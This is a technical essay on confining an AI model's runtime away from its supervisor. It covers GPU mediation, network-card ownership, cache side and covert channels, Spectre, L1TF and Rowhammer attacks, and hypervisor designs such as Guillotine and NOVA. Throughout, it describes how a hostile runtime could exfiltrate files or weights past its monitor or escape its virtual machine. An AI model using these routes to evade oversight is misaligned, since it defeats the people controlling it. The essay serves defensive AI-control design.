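NVIDIA's virtual GPU product (vGPU) lets several virtual machines share a card, with or without MIG. Without MIG, the virtual machines take turns using the card's processors, and each has a fixed share of its memory. The driver in each guest sends work that has to be fast directly to the card, while a manager on the hypervisor handles the sharing. This manager is part of the supervisor's trusted computing base, because it runs on the hypervisor's side and a compromised guest driver can send it requests.

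Every virtual GPU also needs a licence, and its performance falls over time if the guest can't get one. Guests usually get licences from a server, which would give the runtime a reason to have a network connection. The operator should send that traffic through the supervisor or use a licence stored on the machine.

With a mediated interface, the runtime has no direct access to the GPU. It puts each job in shared memory, and a mediator running the GPU driver submits it and returns the result. Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor for AI models, bans direct device access. Mediation gives a supervisor the most control because the mediator can log, refuse or delay every job.

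The interface determines how much the supervisor can observe. If the runtime can submit any GPU program, the mediator receives compiled code and blocks of numbers, which reveal little about what the model is doing. If the interface accepts only text and returns only the model's output, the supervisor can inspect both, and the weights can stay on the mediator's side. But the mediator then has to do much of the runtime's job, and the operator must decide in advance which models and settings it supports.

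The delay can be modest. *FLYT* (Kumar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives virtual machines access to GPUs they don't control. When the virtual machine and GPU were on the same computer and communicated through shared memory, most workloads ran within 12–15% of native speed. Flyt is designed to use GPUs more fully, so these figures don't include the time a supervisor would need to inspect each job.

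The mediator has to copy each job before checking it, for the same reason that the supervisor copies requests. It should also run in its own guest. A hostile job that exploits the GPU driver would then compromise the mediator but not the supervisor, provided the IOMMU blocks the GPU from accessing the supervisor's memory.

### Processes that share one GPU driver

If the runtime and supervisor are two processes on one kernel, they normally share a GPU driver, much of which runs inside that kernel. The runtime calls the driver constantly, so an attacker has a lot of privileged code to search for flaws. Red Hat's argument about shared kernels is therefore stronger when the runtime uses a GPU.

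The IOMMU gives less protection here than it does with virtual machines. It can limit the GPU to the memory the driver has set aside for it, but can't ensure that the driver handles the contents of that memory safely. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* describes an attack that corrupted a GPU's page tables and then used driver bugs to take control of the host, even with the IOMMU on. Error-correcting memory makes such corruption harder but doesn't rule it out. If the same driver were in the runtime's guest, those bugs would give the attacker control of only that guest's kernel.

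Processes on one GPU can also interfere with each other without exploiting any flaw. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out in *Efficient Performance-Aware GPU Sharing with Compatibility and Isolation through Kernel Space Interception* that with existing sharing methods, one program's crash can disrupt all the others. According to NVIDIA, its Multi-Process Service protects each program's memory but doesn't contain errors, while MIG does both.

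Ghost, which Liu and colleagues built into NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, improves this kind of sharing. It gives each process a limit on GPU memory and a share of GPU time. When a process exceeds its memory limit, Ghost moves only that process's pages to main memory. An operator can also freeze one process's GPU work immediately, which would let a supervisor stop the runtime's model while the supervisor's own model kept running.

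These limits matter if the supervisor's model shares a GPU with the runtime, because the runtime could otherwise fill the memory and delay the supervisor's decisions. Liu and colleagues measured ordinary memory contention by running a language model and an image generator together on an A100. The two models needed 56 GB, and the GPU had 40 GB. With earlier sharing software, the slowest 1% of the language model's responses took at least 37 times as long to begin as they should have, and the image generator ran at 8.4% of its normal speed.

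In another test with a similar pair of programs, Ghost cut the median wait for the language model's first word 43-fold compared with the best earlier system. The other program, an image generator, gave up memory when Ghost requested it. A hostile runtime would ignore such requests, but Ghost moves the pages without waiting for a response.

Ghost also did better than MIG when memory was plentiful. On an A100 with 80 GB, the language model's median wait was up to 480 times shorter under Ghost, because MIG could give the model only half of the GPU, which was too little at busy times. The lower-priority programs ran at 88% of the speed they had with MIG.

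Ghost trusts the host kernel, the GPU driver and the card's firmware. It protects a supervisor from a runtime that takes too many resources, but not from one that has taken over the kernel. An operator who chooses Ghost over MIG for two processes gains speed and flexibility, but only software separates the processes.

### Memory inside and between GPUs

The IOMMU checks a GPU's requests to the computer's main memory. Reads and writes inside the card never reach the IOMMU, so the GPU's own memory needs other protection.

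**GPU page tables.** Modern GPUs have their own memory management unit. On NVIDIA cards since the Pascal generation, each process has a separate address space with its own page table, so one process's GPU programs can't read another's data. When a GPU program needs a page that isn't in the card's memory, the GPU batches the resulting faults for the host's driver to handle. Liu and colleagues found that the driver handles faults this way only for memory that programs allocate through a particular interface. For other memory, proprietary firmware on the card controls the page tables, and the driver typically can't see them. Ghost therefore redirects all allocations to the interface it can monitor, which adds about 1% overhead.

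If the runtime's guest has a GPU to itself, an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel controls the driver and, we must assume, everything on the card. This doesn't endanger the supervisor as long as the supervisor keeps nothing on that card. If the runtime and supervisor share a GPU under one kernel, an attacker who takes over that kernel can reach the supervisor's GPU data as well as its main memory.

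**Leftover data.** GPU memory can still hold data after a program ends. If the supervisor's model has used a GPU, its memory may contain text from requests the model judged, including parts of accounts.pdf. The hypervisor can fill a guest's main memory with zeros before reusing it, but this doesn't clear the GPU's memory. Ghost relies on NVIDIA's driver to reinitialize each page before another process gets it. When a whole GPU moves from one guest to another, the operator has to ensure that something clears its memory first. The operator can't trust the new guest's driver to do this, because the new guest may be the attacker.

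**Links between GPUs.** Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over fast direct links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. This traffic doesn't pass through the processor's memory system, so neither EPT nor the IOMMU can restrict it. Red Hat treats the links as a separate layer of isolation. On servers where a switch connects the GPUs, a program called Fabric Manager configures the links, and NVIDIA supports virtual machines with one, two, four or eight GPUs. The operator should run Fabric Manager outside the runtime's guest and allow links only between GPUs that belong to the same guest. MIG avoids the problem because it doesn't support direct transfers between GPUs, but this makes it unsuitable for a model that needs several.

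### Why the supervisor's side should own the network card

An IOMMU restricts which memory a network card can access, but not where the card sends the data. A runtime that controls the card can therefore bypass the supervisor by having the card read accounts.pdf from the runtime's own memory, which the IOMMU allows, and send it over the network. Giving the runtime a virtual function of the card creates the same problem unless something outside the guest filters the virtual function's traffic.

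The card should therefore belong to the supervisor's guest, or to another guest that accepts traffic only from the supervisor. Nesti and colleagues applied the same principle by letting only the safe domain control the motors. The runtime's guest should have no other device that can communicate with the outside, such as a wireless adapter or a disk that another computer can read.

A GPU in the runtime's guest doesn't need to reach the network card either. Some network cards can read GPU memory directly, a feature that NVIDIA supports even with MIG. This helps when training a model across many computers, but it could also let weights or documents leave the machine without passing through the supervisor's checks. An operator who wants to mediate all traffic should turn this feature off and make sure the hardware blocks direct transfers between the GPU and the network card.

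Giving the network card to the supervisor exposes the supervisor's driver and network code to packets from outside, and a flaw in that code could compromise the supervisor. In Steinberg's diagram of NOVA, the network driver and the virtual switch run as separate programs, outside both the guests and the hypervisor's privileged core. An operator can reduce the risk in a similar way by running the network driver alone in a third guest. The supervisor checks each request, encrypts the data for the permitted destination, and passes the encrypted data to the third guest. An attacker who captures that guest can block or misdirect the traffic, but can't read accounts.pdf.

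## What caches and timing reveal across the boundary

Page tables, EPT and the IOMMU control which memory a program or device can read and write, but not how long an access takes. Two guests whose memory never overlaps still run on the same processor, and one guest's work can change how quickly the other's instructions finish. A model runtime that measures these changes can learn about the supervisor without reading any memory it isn't allowed to access.

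### What two guests still share

A cache keeps copies of recently used memory close to the processor, usually in lines of 64 bytes. Each core has its own small first-level (L1) cache, and several cores normally share a larger one. A line's address determines the one set of places where the cache can store it. In a simple 2 MB cache with 16 places per set, addresses a multiple of 128 KB apart belong to the same set.

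The supervisor's list of permitted addresses begins at host-physical address 0x31F402000. If the runtime's guest has a page at 0x25D7C2000, both begin in set 128 of this cache. EPT keeps the two pages apart, but their lines share the same 16 places in the cache. When the supervisor reads its list, it may push out some of the runtime's data, which makes the runtime's next read of that data slower. Many large caches scramble the address before choosing a set, which makes the overlap harder to predict but doesn't remove it.

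The branch predictor uses earlier branches in the code to predict which instructions will come next. Two guests that take turns on a core share its branch predictor, so they may affect each other's predictions. Many cores run two hardware threads at once, which Intel calls Hyper-Threading, and the two threads share the L1 cache continuously. All the cores share the memory chips and the buses to them. *Hypervisor Isolation* (Hertogh, 2022) lists many more shared parts that researchers have used to pass information, including the translation cache and the random number generator.

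Two processes also share all of this hardware, and they often map the same physical copy of a library. Timing can then reveal which part of the library the supervisor has just used. Giving the supervisor separate copies of its files prevents this more precise observation and also helps against page-cache flaws.

### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel leaks a party's information without that party intending it, while a covert channel lets two parties deliberately signal to each other through something nobody designed for communication.

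Side channels threaten the supervisor's secrets, such as the real passwords and keys that it keeps from the runtime. Because these secrets are small (an encryption key may have only 32 bytes), even a leak of one byte a second matters. Programmers can reduce the risk by writing code whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on the secret.

The runtime could use a covert channel to send data out without making a request to the supervisor. Suppose another guest on the same computer has a network connection and cooperates with the runtime. The runtime could signal the contents of accounts.pdf to that guest by varying how heavily it uses a shared cache. The channel's speed limits how much data can leave this way. At 100 bytes a second, the 300 KB file would take 50 minutes, but 16 GB of weights would take about five years.

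Careful programming can't close a covert channel, because the sender and receiver are cooperating. The operator has to remove either the hardware they share or the receiver. If only the supervisor has a network connection, no other program on the computer can receive the runtime's signals and send the data out. The runtime can still encode data in the order or timing of permitted requests, which the owner of a permitted server could decode. Separate hardware doesn't prevent this, but the supervisor can reduce how much data gets through by limiting requests or sending them on a fixed schedule.

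### Foreshadow-NG and its return in 2025

In speculative execution, a processor saves time by guessing the outcome of a branch or a check and executing the next instructions before the outcome is known. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but any memory those instructions loaded stays in the cache, and a program may be able to recover the data by timing memory accesses. On some processors, speculative instructions could also use data before the processor had finished checking whether they were allowed to access it.

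Foreshadow-NG, an attack disclosed in 2018, broke the rule that every address a guest uses must go through EPT. Intel calls the underlying flaw L1 Terminal Fault, or L1TF. When an affected processor reached a guest page-table entry marked not present, it stopped translating before EPT but still looked up the entry's address in the L1 cache, as though it were a host-physical address. If the cache held data from that address, speculative instructions could use it. A captured guest kernel could therefore leak another guest's data if that data was in the L1 cache of the core running the kernel.

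The flaw affects Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation, and Intel fixed it in later hardware. On affected processors, the hypervisor flushes the L1 data cache before it enters a guest. Intel's *L1 Terminal Fault* describes a command that does this without flushing the larger caches. According to *L1TF* in the Linux kernel documentation, Linux flushes only on some entries by default, because flushing on every entry is slower. Flushing doesn't help if a second thread on the same core refills the cache while the guest runs. The operator therefore also has to turn off the second thread or use core scheduling, which lets only guests that trust each other share a core.

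In 2018 Phoronix's *An Early Look At The L1 Terminal Fault "L1TF" Performance Impact* found that the default fix slowed a PostgreSQL database in a virtual machine by several percent. Turning off Hyper-Threading can reduce performance far more, since ServeTheHome regularly saw Hyper-Threading improve performance by 30%.

L1TF also works between processes. Ubuntu's *L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF)* warns that a malicious process could read another's data from the L1 cache of a core they share. Fixing this case slows the computer less, because the kernel writes both processes' page tables and can ensure that absent entries contain only harmless addresses. A hypervisor can't do the same for a guest that writes its own page tables. ServeTheHome reported Intel figures that generally showed a performance loss of no more than 1% on computers without virtual machines.

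*Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, 2025) gets around the usual defences for virtual machines by combining L1TF with a common pattern in hypervisor code, in which the hypervisor checks that a position in a list is valid and then reads from it. If the processor guesses the result of the check wrongly, the hypervisor speculatively loads data from outside the list into the L1 cache, where a guest on the core's other thread can leak it through L1TF. Core scheduling keeps mutually untrusted guests off the same core, but it normally still lets the hypervisor run beside a guest.

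The researchers rented machines from Google and Amazon and, with both companies' permission, attacked only their own virtual machines. On Google's cloud, they recovered a web server's private key from another virtual machine in 25 of 28 runs, after 14.2 hours on average. When they added heavy disk, network and cache activity, all ten runs succeeded. Neither company's monitoring detected the attack.

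On Amazon's cloud, the same attack leaked data about the host but none from other guests. Amazon's hypervisor leaves guest memory out of its own page tables, so an attacker can't make it load that memory. Google has since deployed a similar defence, in which the hypervisor normally runs with page tables that omit sensitive data, and Linux has removed the code that the attack used. Hertogh and colleagues say that unmapping memory has a small effect on performance, but that only corrected hardware or turning off EPT stops L1TF completely.

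Affected processors are still in use. Hertogh and colleagues estimate from the companies' published specifications that 4 of Amazon's 10 Intel-based general-purpose machine types and 4 of Google's 20 Intel-based types may use them. An operator who wants to separate a runtime from its supervisor should choose a newer processor, which needs no software fix for this flaw.

### Attacks on branch prediction

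Spectre attacks, first disclosed in 2018, make a victim's code execute speculatively in ways that leak data. One form, Spectre v2, manipulates the branch predictor so that the processor speculatively jumps to code the attacker chooses. Defences against it are meant to stop one program, kernel or guest from influencing another's branch predictions. Three findings from 2025 and 2026 showed gaps in this separation.

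VUSec's *Training Solo* (2025) describes attacks in which the victim's own branches mistrain the predictor. On recent Intel processors, the attacks leaked kernel memory at up to 17 KB a second, fast enough to read accounts.pdf in about 18 seconds. The paper also reports two hardware flaws that broke the separation completely, allowing leaks between processes, between guests, and from the hypervisor to a guest. Cascade Lake is among the processor generations on which guest-host separation is broken. Intel and Linux issued microcode and kernel updates.

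VMScape, also from 2025, attacks QEMU, the program that supplies a guest's virtual devices. According to the abstract reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering, a malicious KVM guest on an AMD Zen 4 processor read memory from an unmodified QEMU process at 32 bytes a second and exposed disk-encryption keys. Linux already cleared the branch predictor when switching between processes, but QEMU can run straight after a VM exit without a process switch, so Linux didn't clear it in that case.

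The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists AMD's whole Zen series, a Hygon family, and several Intel generations as affected, including Skylake, Cascade Lake, and Alder Lake and newer. Linux now clears the predictor after a VM exit if QEMU is about to run. The researchers who found VMScape say this selective clearing has minimal impact on performance in common scenarios. The patch description in Tenable's *CVE-2025-40300* says the impact is greatest for work that often switches between the hypervisor and QEMU. Linux Journal's *VMScape* notes that clearing the predictor at every VM exit, a more cautious option, may slow the system more. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* says other fixes may be faster on some of its processors.

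A runtime that exchanges requests through shared memory and has its own GPU should rarely need QEMU, so this fix would probably slow it only slightly. The operator should also keep the supervisor's keys out of the QEMU process that serves the runtime's guest.

The 2026 finding, Interrupt Injection, matters most when the runtime and supervisor are separate processes. Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT showed that an unprivileged program could make a hardware interrupt arrive after the kernel had cleaned the branch predictor but before the kernel used the predictor. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* reports that they read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 2 processor with all of Linux's default Spectre v2 defences on. They obtained the system's password hashes in five of ten attempts.

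The kernel's mapping of all physical memory includes the supervisor's private pages, so this attack could leak them too. If the runtime has its own virtual machine, the same attack on its guest kernel exposes only that guest's memory.

AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, though the researchers demonstrated the attack only on Zen 1 and Zen 2. AMD attributes the problem to how Linux implemented the defence. The Linux fix makes the kernel act as though the interrupted cleaning sequence had finished (The Hacker News, 2026). The kernel does this extra work only when an interrupt arrives during the sequence, so the fix should slow the system very little.

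Some new findings don't need a new fix. In April, AMD (2026) reviewed a report of an issue affecting all Zen processors and concluded that its existing Spectre guidance already covered it.

Language runtimes give the weakest protection, because both programs share one process. In August 2026 researchers disclosed a Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers, which runs many customers' code in this way. The attack leaked a login token from a neighbouring program at up to 12 bits a second, 360 times as fast as a 2021 attack. According to The Hacker News, Cloudflare responded by improving how it moves suspicious programs into separate processes and by adding memory protection keys.

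The table shows which boundaries these attacks cross, together with Rowhammer, which changes data instead of leaking it.

| Attack | Two processes | Two virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| L1TF (2018) | Yes, on a shared core | Yes, on a shared core |
| L1TF with hypervisor code (2025) | Not applicable, because it needs a hypervisor | Yes, including memory of guests on other cores |
| Training Solo's hardware flaws (2025) | Yes | Yes |
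| VMScape (2025) | No, because the process switch clears the predictor | From QEMU's memory to its guest |
| Interrupt Injection (2026) | Yes, through the shared kernel | Shown only within one kernel |
| Rowhammer | Yes | Yes |

### Rowhammer changes memory without writing to it

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program makes the chip activate one row often enough, nearby cells can lose their charge and their bits can flip. This is called Rowhammer. Neither page tables nor EPT prevents it, because the program only accesses memory it is allowed to use.

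A flipped bit could change an entry in the supervisor's list of permitted addresses, but a flip in an EPT entry would be worse. If a single bit changed in the entry for the runtime's page at 0x25D7C9000, the entry could point to 0x25D7C8000. If that page belonged to the supervisor, the processor would let the runtime access it. The GPUBreach attack used bit flips in a GPU's memory to corrupt the GPU's page tables.

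Rowhammer exploits a weakness in memory chips, so it can affect computers with any make of processor. An attacker has to find cells that flip easily and lie close to useful data. Hertogh and colleagues note that this may be easier for a guest that learns its own host-physical addresses, as L1TF allows.

Manufacturers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them. Refreshing all rows more often also helps, but leaves less time for normal accesses. Error-correcting memory typically stores 8 extra bits for every 64. It corrects one flipped bit in each group and detects two, but may miss three or more. Even a detected error may stop the computer, which also stops the supervisor.

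An operator can also keep unused rows between the runtime's memory and memory used by other software. This wastes some memory, and the hypervisor needs a map from physical addresses to rows in the chips.

### Flushing, separate cores and partitioned caches

The remedies differ in how much hardware the runtime still shares with the supervisor and the hypervisor.

| Remedy | What remains shared | Existing hardware |
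|---|---|---|
| Flushing on a switch | Anything not flushed, and the whole core if a second thread is active | Yes |
| Separate cores | Larger caches, memory chips, buses and power | Yes |
| Separate cores and a partitioned cache | Memory chips, buses and power | Some processors |
| Core slicing | The same, but no hypervisor code runs on the runtime's cores | Prototypes only |
| Guillotine | A memory region for requests, and the devices behind the hypervisor | No |

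Flushing is the easiest defense to add to an existing system, but each flush clears only certain parts of the processor. The fix for L1TF was to clear the data cache, and the fix for VMScape was to clear the branch predictor. Developers had to learn of each flaw before they could add the right flush.

Running the model and its supervisor on separate cores removes leaks through core-local hardware, including some that nobody has found yet. Hertogh cites an analysis in which all five branch predictors and 10 of 14 covert channels were local to one core, and 19 of 20 speculative-execution attacks used a core-local channel. Large cloud companies already avoid running two customers on one core for most machine types, but the hypervisor still runs on each customer's cores after a VM exit.

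Hertogh changed KVM so that almost all of the hypervisor ran on a different core from the guest. Each VM exit took about 3,200 cycles longer. Most basic operating-system tests showed little change, though opening and closing a file took about 10% longer. A web server handled 4.9% fewer requests than in an ordinary guest with one virtual processor, and 49% fewer than in a guest that could use both cores.

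The second comparison is harsh, because the hypervisor's core was busy only 7.2% of the time. Hertogh estimates that that core could serve 14 guest cores, but lacked the network hardware to test this properly. *Quarantine*, a later paper on the same idea, reports protection against 24 of the 27 known speculative-execution attacks on Intel processors, with an average slowdown of 11.2% on a set of operating-system tests.

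This remedy suits an AI supervisor well. On a 16-core computer, reserving one core for the supervisor and one for the hypervisor would take up an eighth of the cores. If the model runs mostly on a GPU, losing those two cores would probably not slow the runtime noticeably.

Separate cores usually share a large cache, which some processors can partition. Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *Core slicing*, tested this on a small RISC-V computer by giving each core 4 of the 16 places in every cache set. A neighbour that used the cache heavily slowed one program by almost 50% without the partition, but slowed every program by less than 5% with it. A partition also closes the covert channel through that cache, but leaves each program with less cache even when its neighbour is idle.

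### Core slicing

Core slicing removes the hypervisor from the guest's cores. Each guest gets a fixed slice of the computer, with its own cores, memory and virtual devices, and fully controls those cores until the slice ends. A slice manager on another core decides how to divide the machine.

Core slicing must still stop a fully privileged guest from using another slice's memory. Zhou and colleagues propose registers in each core that list the permitted ranges of physical memory. Trusted start-up code fills in and locks these registers before the guest starts. Even the guest's kernel can't unlock them, because that requires a core reset, which only the manager's trusted part can order. The processor compares each physical address with a few ranges, so core slicing needs no second set of page tables.

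The x86 prototype lacked these registers and so provided no security, but the researchers could use it to measure speed. Programs in a slice ran as fast as on an undivided computer. In an ordinary virtual machine, a graph-analysis program ran 10% slower and a database handled 12% fewer requests. The trusted software in the RISC-V version had 4,826 lines of code.

The design also seems to need little extra hardware. On a small RISC-V design, doubling the number of range registers from 16 to 32 took 3% more chip resources, and separate resets for each core took another 1.7%. Each slice needs contiguous memory, which could leave free memory in pieces too small to use. Using two months of records from a Microsoft cloud cluster, the researchers found that fewer than 0.3% of virtual machines would have failed to get a contiguous region, and that none would have failed if each could use three.

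Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Rowhammer, leaks through power use and the memory bus, and some leaks between cores remain. Two guest slices may never share memory, so the design also rules out the shared-memory channel that a runtime and supervisor would use. Each guest does share a region with the slice manager, so the supervisor could run beside the manager or pass its messages through it. Either choice would add code to the most sensitive part of the system.

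No mainstream x86 or Arm processor has the locked registers and separate resets that core slicing requires. Even on the researchers' RISC-V board, unlocking the registers required restarting the whole computer.

### Guillotine: separate cores and separate memory

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) gives the model and the hypervisor separate memory as well as separate cores. The design is meant for a model that might study its own confinement and look for a way out. Such a model should learn as little as possible about the hypervisor, so the paper rejects ordinary virtualization, in which the model and the hypervisor leave traces in the same core.

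The model runs on model cores and the hypervisor runs on hypervisor cores, each set with its own caches and memory. No bus connects the model cores to the hypervisor's caches or memory, so the runtime can't access the hypervisor's memory with any address. Model cores therefore don't need extended page tables.

The connection is deliberately one-sided. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its registers, run it one instruction at a time or turn it off. While the model core is paused, the hypervisor core can read and write its memory. It can also clear the model core's caches and predictors, in case the model has hidden information there to find later.

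The runtime makes requests through a separate region of memory that both sides can access. To send accounts.pdf, it would write its request there and interrupt a hypervisor core. The hypervisor would check the request, operate the network card itself and put the result in the same region. A hardware limit on interrupts stops the runtime from overwhelming the hypervisor. As with any shared memory, the hypervisor must copy each request before checking it.

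This would stop leaks through shared caches and branch predictors. It should also stop the runtime from using Rowhammer on the hypervisor's memory, provided the two use separate memory chips. The runtime could still measure how long replies take and vary the timing of its own requests, so some side and covert channels would remain.

Guillotine also includes physical controls, from disconnecting the cables to destroying the machine. Seven administrators oversee these controls. Five must agree to relax a restriction, but three can tighten one.

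All of this is a proposal in a workshop paper. It needs new processors, and Mickens and colleagues present no prototype or measurements. They accept that it would make models more expensive to run, and they suggest requiring it by law for dangerous models or reducing the legal liability of companies that use it.

Some of the overhead is predictable. The hypervisor needs its own cores and memory, which may often be idle. It also has to handle every GPU job, because model cores can't access devices directly. This would slow GPU work somewhat, as it does in Flyt, even without any inspection.

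Coding agents would have a more basic problem. Guillotine stops model cores from creating new executable pages, so that a model can't add to its own code. But a coding agent constantly compiles and runs programs. Those programs would have to run somewhere else, with a boundary of their own.

An operator can get much of this separation today by running the supervisor on a second computer, connected to the first by a cable, so that the two share no cores, caches or memory chips. The supervisor would lose Guillotine's ability to pause the model and examine its memory, but a supervisor that only checks tool calls doesn't need it.

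## The hypervisor's own code must be trusted

The processor enforces whatever the hypervisor writes into EPT, including mistakes. The runtime can't reach the supervisor's list of permitted addresses at 0x31F402000 because the hypervisor left the necessary entries empty. If a bug made the hypervisor map the list's page into the runtime's guest, the processor would let the runtime edit the list without an EPT violation. An attacker who can run code inside the hypervisor can create the same mapping deliberately.

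The hypervisor's helper programs can be just as dangerous if they have too much power. *Security and Performance in the Delegated User-level Virtualization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that if QEMU could edit a guest's second-stage tables, it could access any physical page in the computer. The boundary's safety therefore depends on how much of this code a hostile guest can reach and how many flaws it contains.

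### What a guest can reach

A guest can make the hypervisor or its helpers process its input in several ways:

- VM-exit handlers sometimes have to emulate an instruction, which means reading its bytes from guest memory, decoding them and doing in software what the processor would have done. A hostile guest can choose the most obscure instructions.
- Hypercalls are requests from a guest to the hypervisor, much like a process's system calls to a kernel. Xen's guests use them to map the pages that other guests have granted them.
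- Emulated devices respond when the guest reads or writes their registers. The code behind them has to cope with any sequence of values, including ones that no normal driver would send.
- Shared queues, such as virtio's, contain addresses and lengths that the guest chose and can change while the device software is reading them.

Chen and colleagues examined the 111 KVM vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue from 2008 to 2022. Of these, 80 endangered the host kernel, all of them in code that serves guests while they run rather than in code that starts the hypervisor, allocates physical resources or handles emergencies. The last column of the table shows how many of these vulnerabilities would have stayed in the kernel if KVM's developers had moved as much code out of it as earlier research designs did.

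| Part of KVM | Flaws that endangered the host | Flaws that would have stayed in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction emulation | 19 | 10 |
| Interrupts | 18 | 18 |
| Handling of VM exits | 17 | 17 |
| Virtual devices | 12 | 0 |
| Memory | 10 | 2 |
| Interfaces for guests that cooperate with the hypervisor | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 47 |

Most of these flaws (52) could only crash or block the host. A crash would stop both the supervisor and the runtime, so accounts.pdf would not leave the computer. Seven could leak data. The other 21 could give a guest higher privileges, and an attacker with full control of the host kernel can rewrite EPT. Chen and colleagues mention a Google expert who took two months to turn one KVM flaw into a working escape. AI tools have probably shortened that work since.

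### Device emulation and Firecracker

With KVM, each virtual machine usually has its own QEMU process on the host. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one of QEMU's emulated devices takes over that process, not the hypervisor. KVM lets a QEMU process give its guest only memory the process itself can access, so the attacker still can't map the supervisor's pages.

However, the attacker now controls an ordinary process on the host, and the host's kernel also runs the supervisor's virtual machine. The attacker would have been in the same position if the operator had run the runtime and supervisor as two processes. A single flaw in the host kernel would then expose the supervisor. The operator can filter QEMU's system calls, but QEMU needs many of them. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of an Ubuntu release in which QEMU needed up to 270 different system calls,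 more than any other package.

Firecracker is Amazon's replacement for QEMU, designed to run many customers' small programs on one computer, each in its own virtual machine. It still uses KVM, but it emulates only a disk, a network card, a serial console and a few basic functions. The version that Agache and colleagues describe has no BIOS, PCI bus, USB, sound or video, and it can't move a running virtual machine to another computer. It has about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU. It is written in Rust, which, like gVisor's Go, prevents many memory errors.

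Each virtual machine adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead and starts running its application within 125 milliseconds. An operator could therefore give an agent a fresh virtual machine for every task, and an attacker who took control of one guest kernel would lose that control when the task ended. But without a PCI bus, the operator can't assign a GPU to the guest, so a runtime that needs a GPU would have to use a mediated interface.

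Firecracker relies on Linux to schedule processors, manage memory and access disks. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this gives it a larger trusted computing base. In defence of the design, they cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code. In their experience, this is mostly the code that programs like Firecracker call. That is reassuring about normal operation, but an attacker who took control of the Firecracker process could call any other kernel code that its filters allowed.

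### How much code each arrangement trusts

The table's 2010 figures come from *NOVA* (Steinberg and Kauer, 2010), its 2020 figures from Agache and colleagues, and its 2023 figures from Chen and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Lines of code with the highest privilege | Lines of code in helpers |
|---|---|---|
| KVM with QEMU | Linux: 200,000 after trimming (2010). KVM: 20,000 (2010), 120,000 (2020), 142,000 (2023) | QEMU: 140,000 after trimming (2010), over 1.4 million in full (2020) |
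| KVM with Firecracker | Linux and KVM, as above | Firecracker: 50,000 (2020) |
| Xen with its management guest | Xen: 100,000 (2010), 345,000 (2023) | Linux: 200,000 after trimming. QEMU: 140,000 after trimming (2010) |
| NOVA | 9,000 (2010) | 27,000 (2010) |

Figures from different years aren't directly comparable, because the programs grew and the researchers counted differently. For example, Steinberg and Kauer left out QEMU's code for processors other than x86. Their 2010 totals are 360,000 lines for KVM with QEMU, 440,000 for Xen and 36,000 for NOVA. Steinberg and Kauer designed NOVA, but their assumptions favour its rivals, because they counted a Linux kernel without unnecessary drivers, file systems or networking, and few operators run a kernel that small.

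Xen is a Type 1 hypervisor, yet it requires trusting more code in total than KVM does. Xen itself is small compared with Linux, but it depends on a management guest that runs Linux and QEMU. In the usual configuration, this guest creates the other virtual machines, and Xen lets it map their memory to do so. An attacker who takes over the management guest can therefore reach the supervisor without finding a flaw in Xen.

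Some other Type 1 hypervisors are also large. In 2010, VMware's ESXi had about 200,000 lines of code, including device drivers. Microsoft's Hyper-V had at least 100,000 and also depended on a privileged copy of Windows Server. NOVA is also Type 1 but has only about a twelfth of Xen's total. An operator who wants a small trusted computing base can check which programs are able to change the second-stage tables or map a guest's memory.

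Line counts give only a rough idea of the risk, because most bugs are useless to an attacker and a guest can't reach all of the code. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) quotes a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, which would mean 36 to 108 bugs in NOVA and 440 to 1,320 in the Xen arrangement.

### Moving the hypervisor's work out of the kernel

NOVA keeps its privileged core small by giving each virtual machine its own monitor, an ordinary program that emulates devices and difficult instructions. When a VM exit requires emulation, the core sends the guest's state to the monitor in a message, and the monitor replies with the new state. The guest can't make hypercalls to the core.

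To reach the supervisor, an attacker in the runtime's guest would first have to take over the runtime's monitor. Because that monitor has no special privileges and no direct channel to the supervisor's monitor, the attacker would then need a second flaw, either in the core's hypercalls or in a driver that both monitors use. The runtime's monitor is therefore outside the supervisor's trusted computing base, although the supervisor's own monitor is inside it.

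Chen and colleagues argue that this approach can't go far enough on existing processors, because only kernel-mode code may handle VM exits and install second-stage tables. By their count, 47 of KVM's 80 dangerous flaws would have remained in the kernel. That is a good argument against fixing KVM this way, but it applies less to NOVA, whose core is different, much smaller code.

Moving more of the hypervisor's work into ordinary programs also slows the system, because requests must pass through the kernel more often. When a guest on an x86-64 computer reads a register of a device that QEMU emulates, the processor spends 4,119 cycles on the request, about 59% of them on passing it through the kernel.

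Chen and colleagues' own design, DuVisor, changes the processor so that most VM exits go straight to an ordinary program. Each virtual machine has its own copy of this program, which handles the exit, edits the guest's second-stage table and resumes the guest. A small driver in the host kernel allocates memory and deals with serious errors. Interrupts from physical devices still go to the kernel.

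DuVisor lets an ordinary program write a second-stage table, which would normally be dangerous. To make this safe, the processor checks each final physical address against a list of permitted ranges that only the kernel driver can change. If an attacker took control of the runtime's copy of DuVisor and entered 0x31F402000 in the table, the processor would block access to that address because it is outside the runtime's ranges, and would alert the driver. Core slicing uses a similar check, but without second-stage tables.

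DuVisor has about 7,000 lines of Rust, and its driver adds 337 lines to Linux. Its overhead was below 5% in tests on a simulated RISC-V processor, but no x86 or Arm processor has the hardware it needs. DuVisor greatly reduces the kernel code that a guest can attack directly, but the whole host kernel remains in its trusted computing base. An attacker who takes control of DuVisor can go on to attack Linux through system calls.

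### What the seL4 and CertiKOS proofs cover

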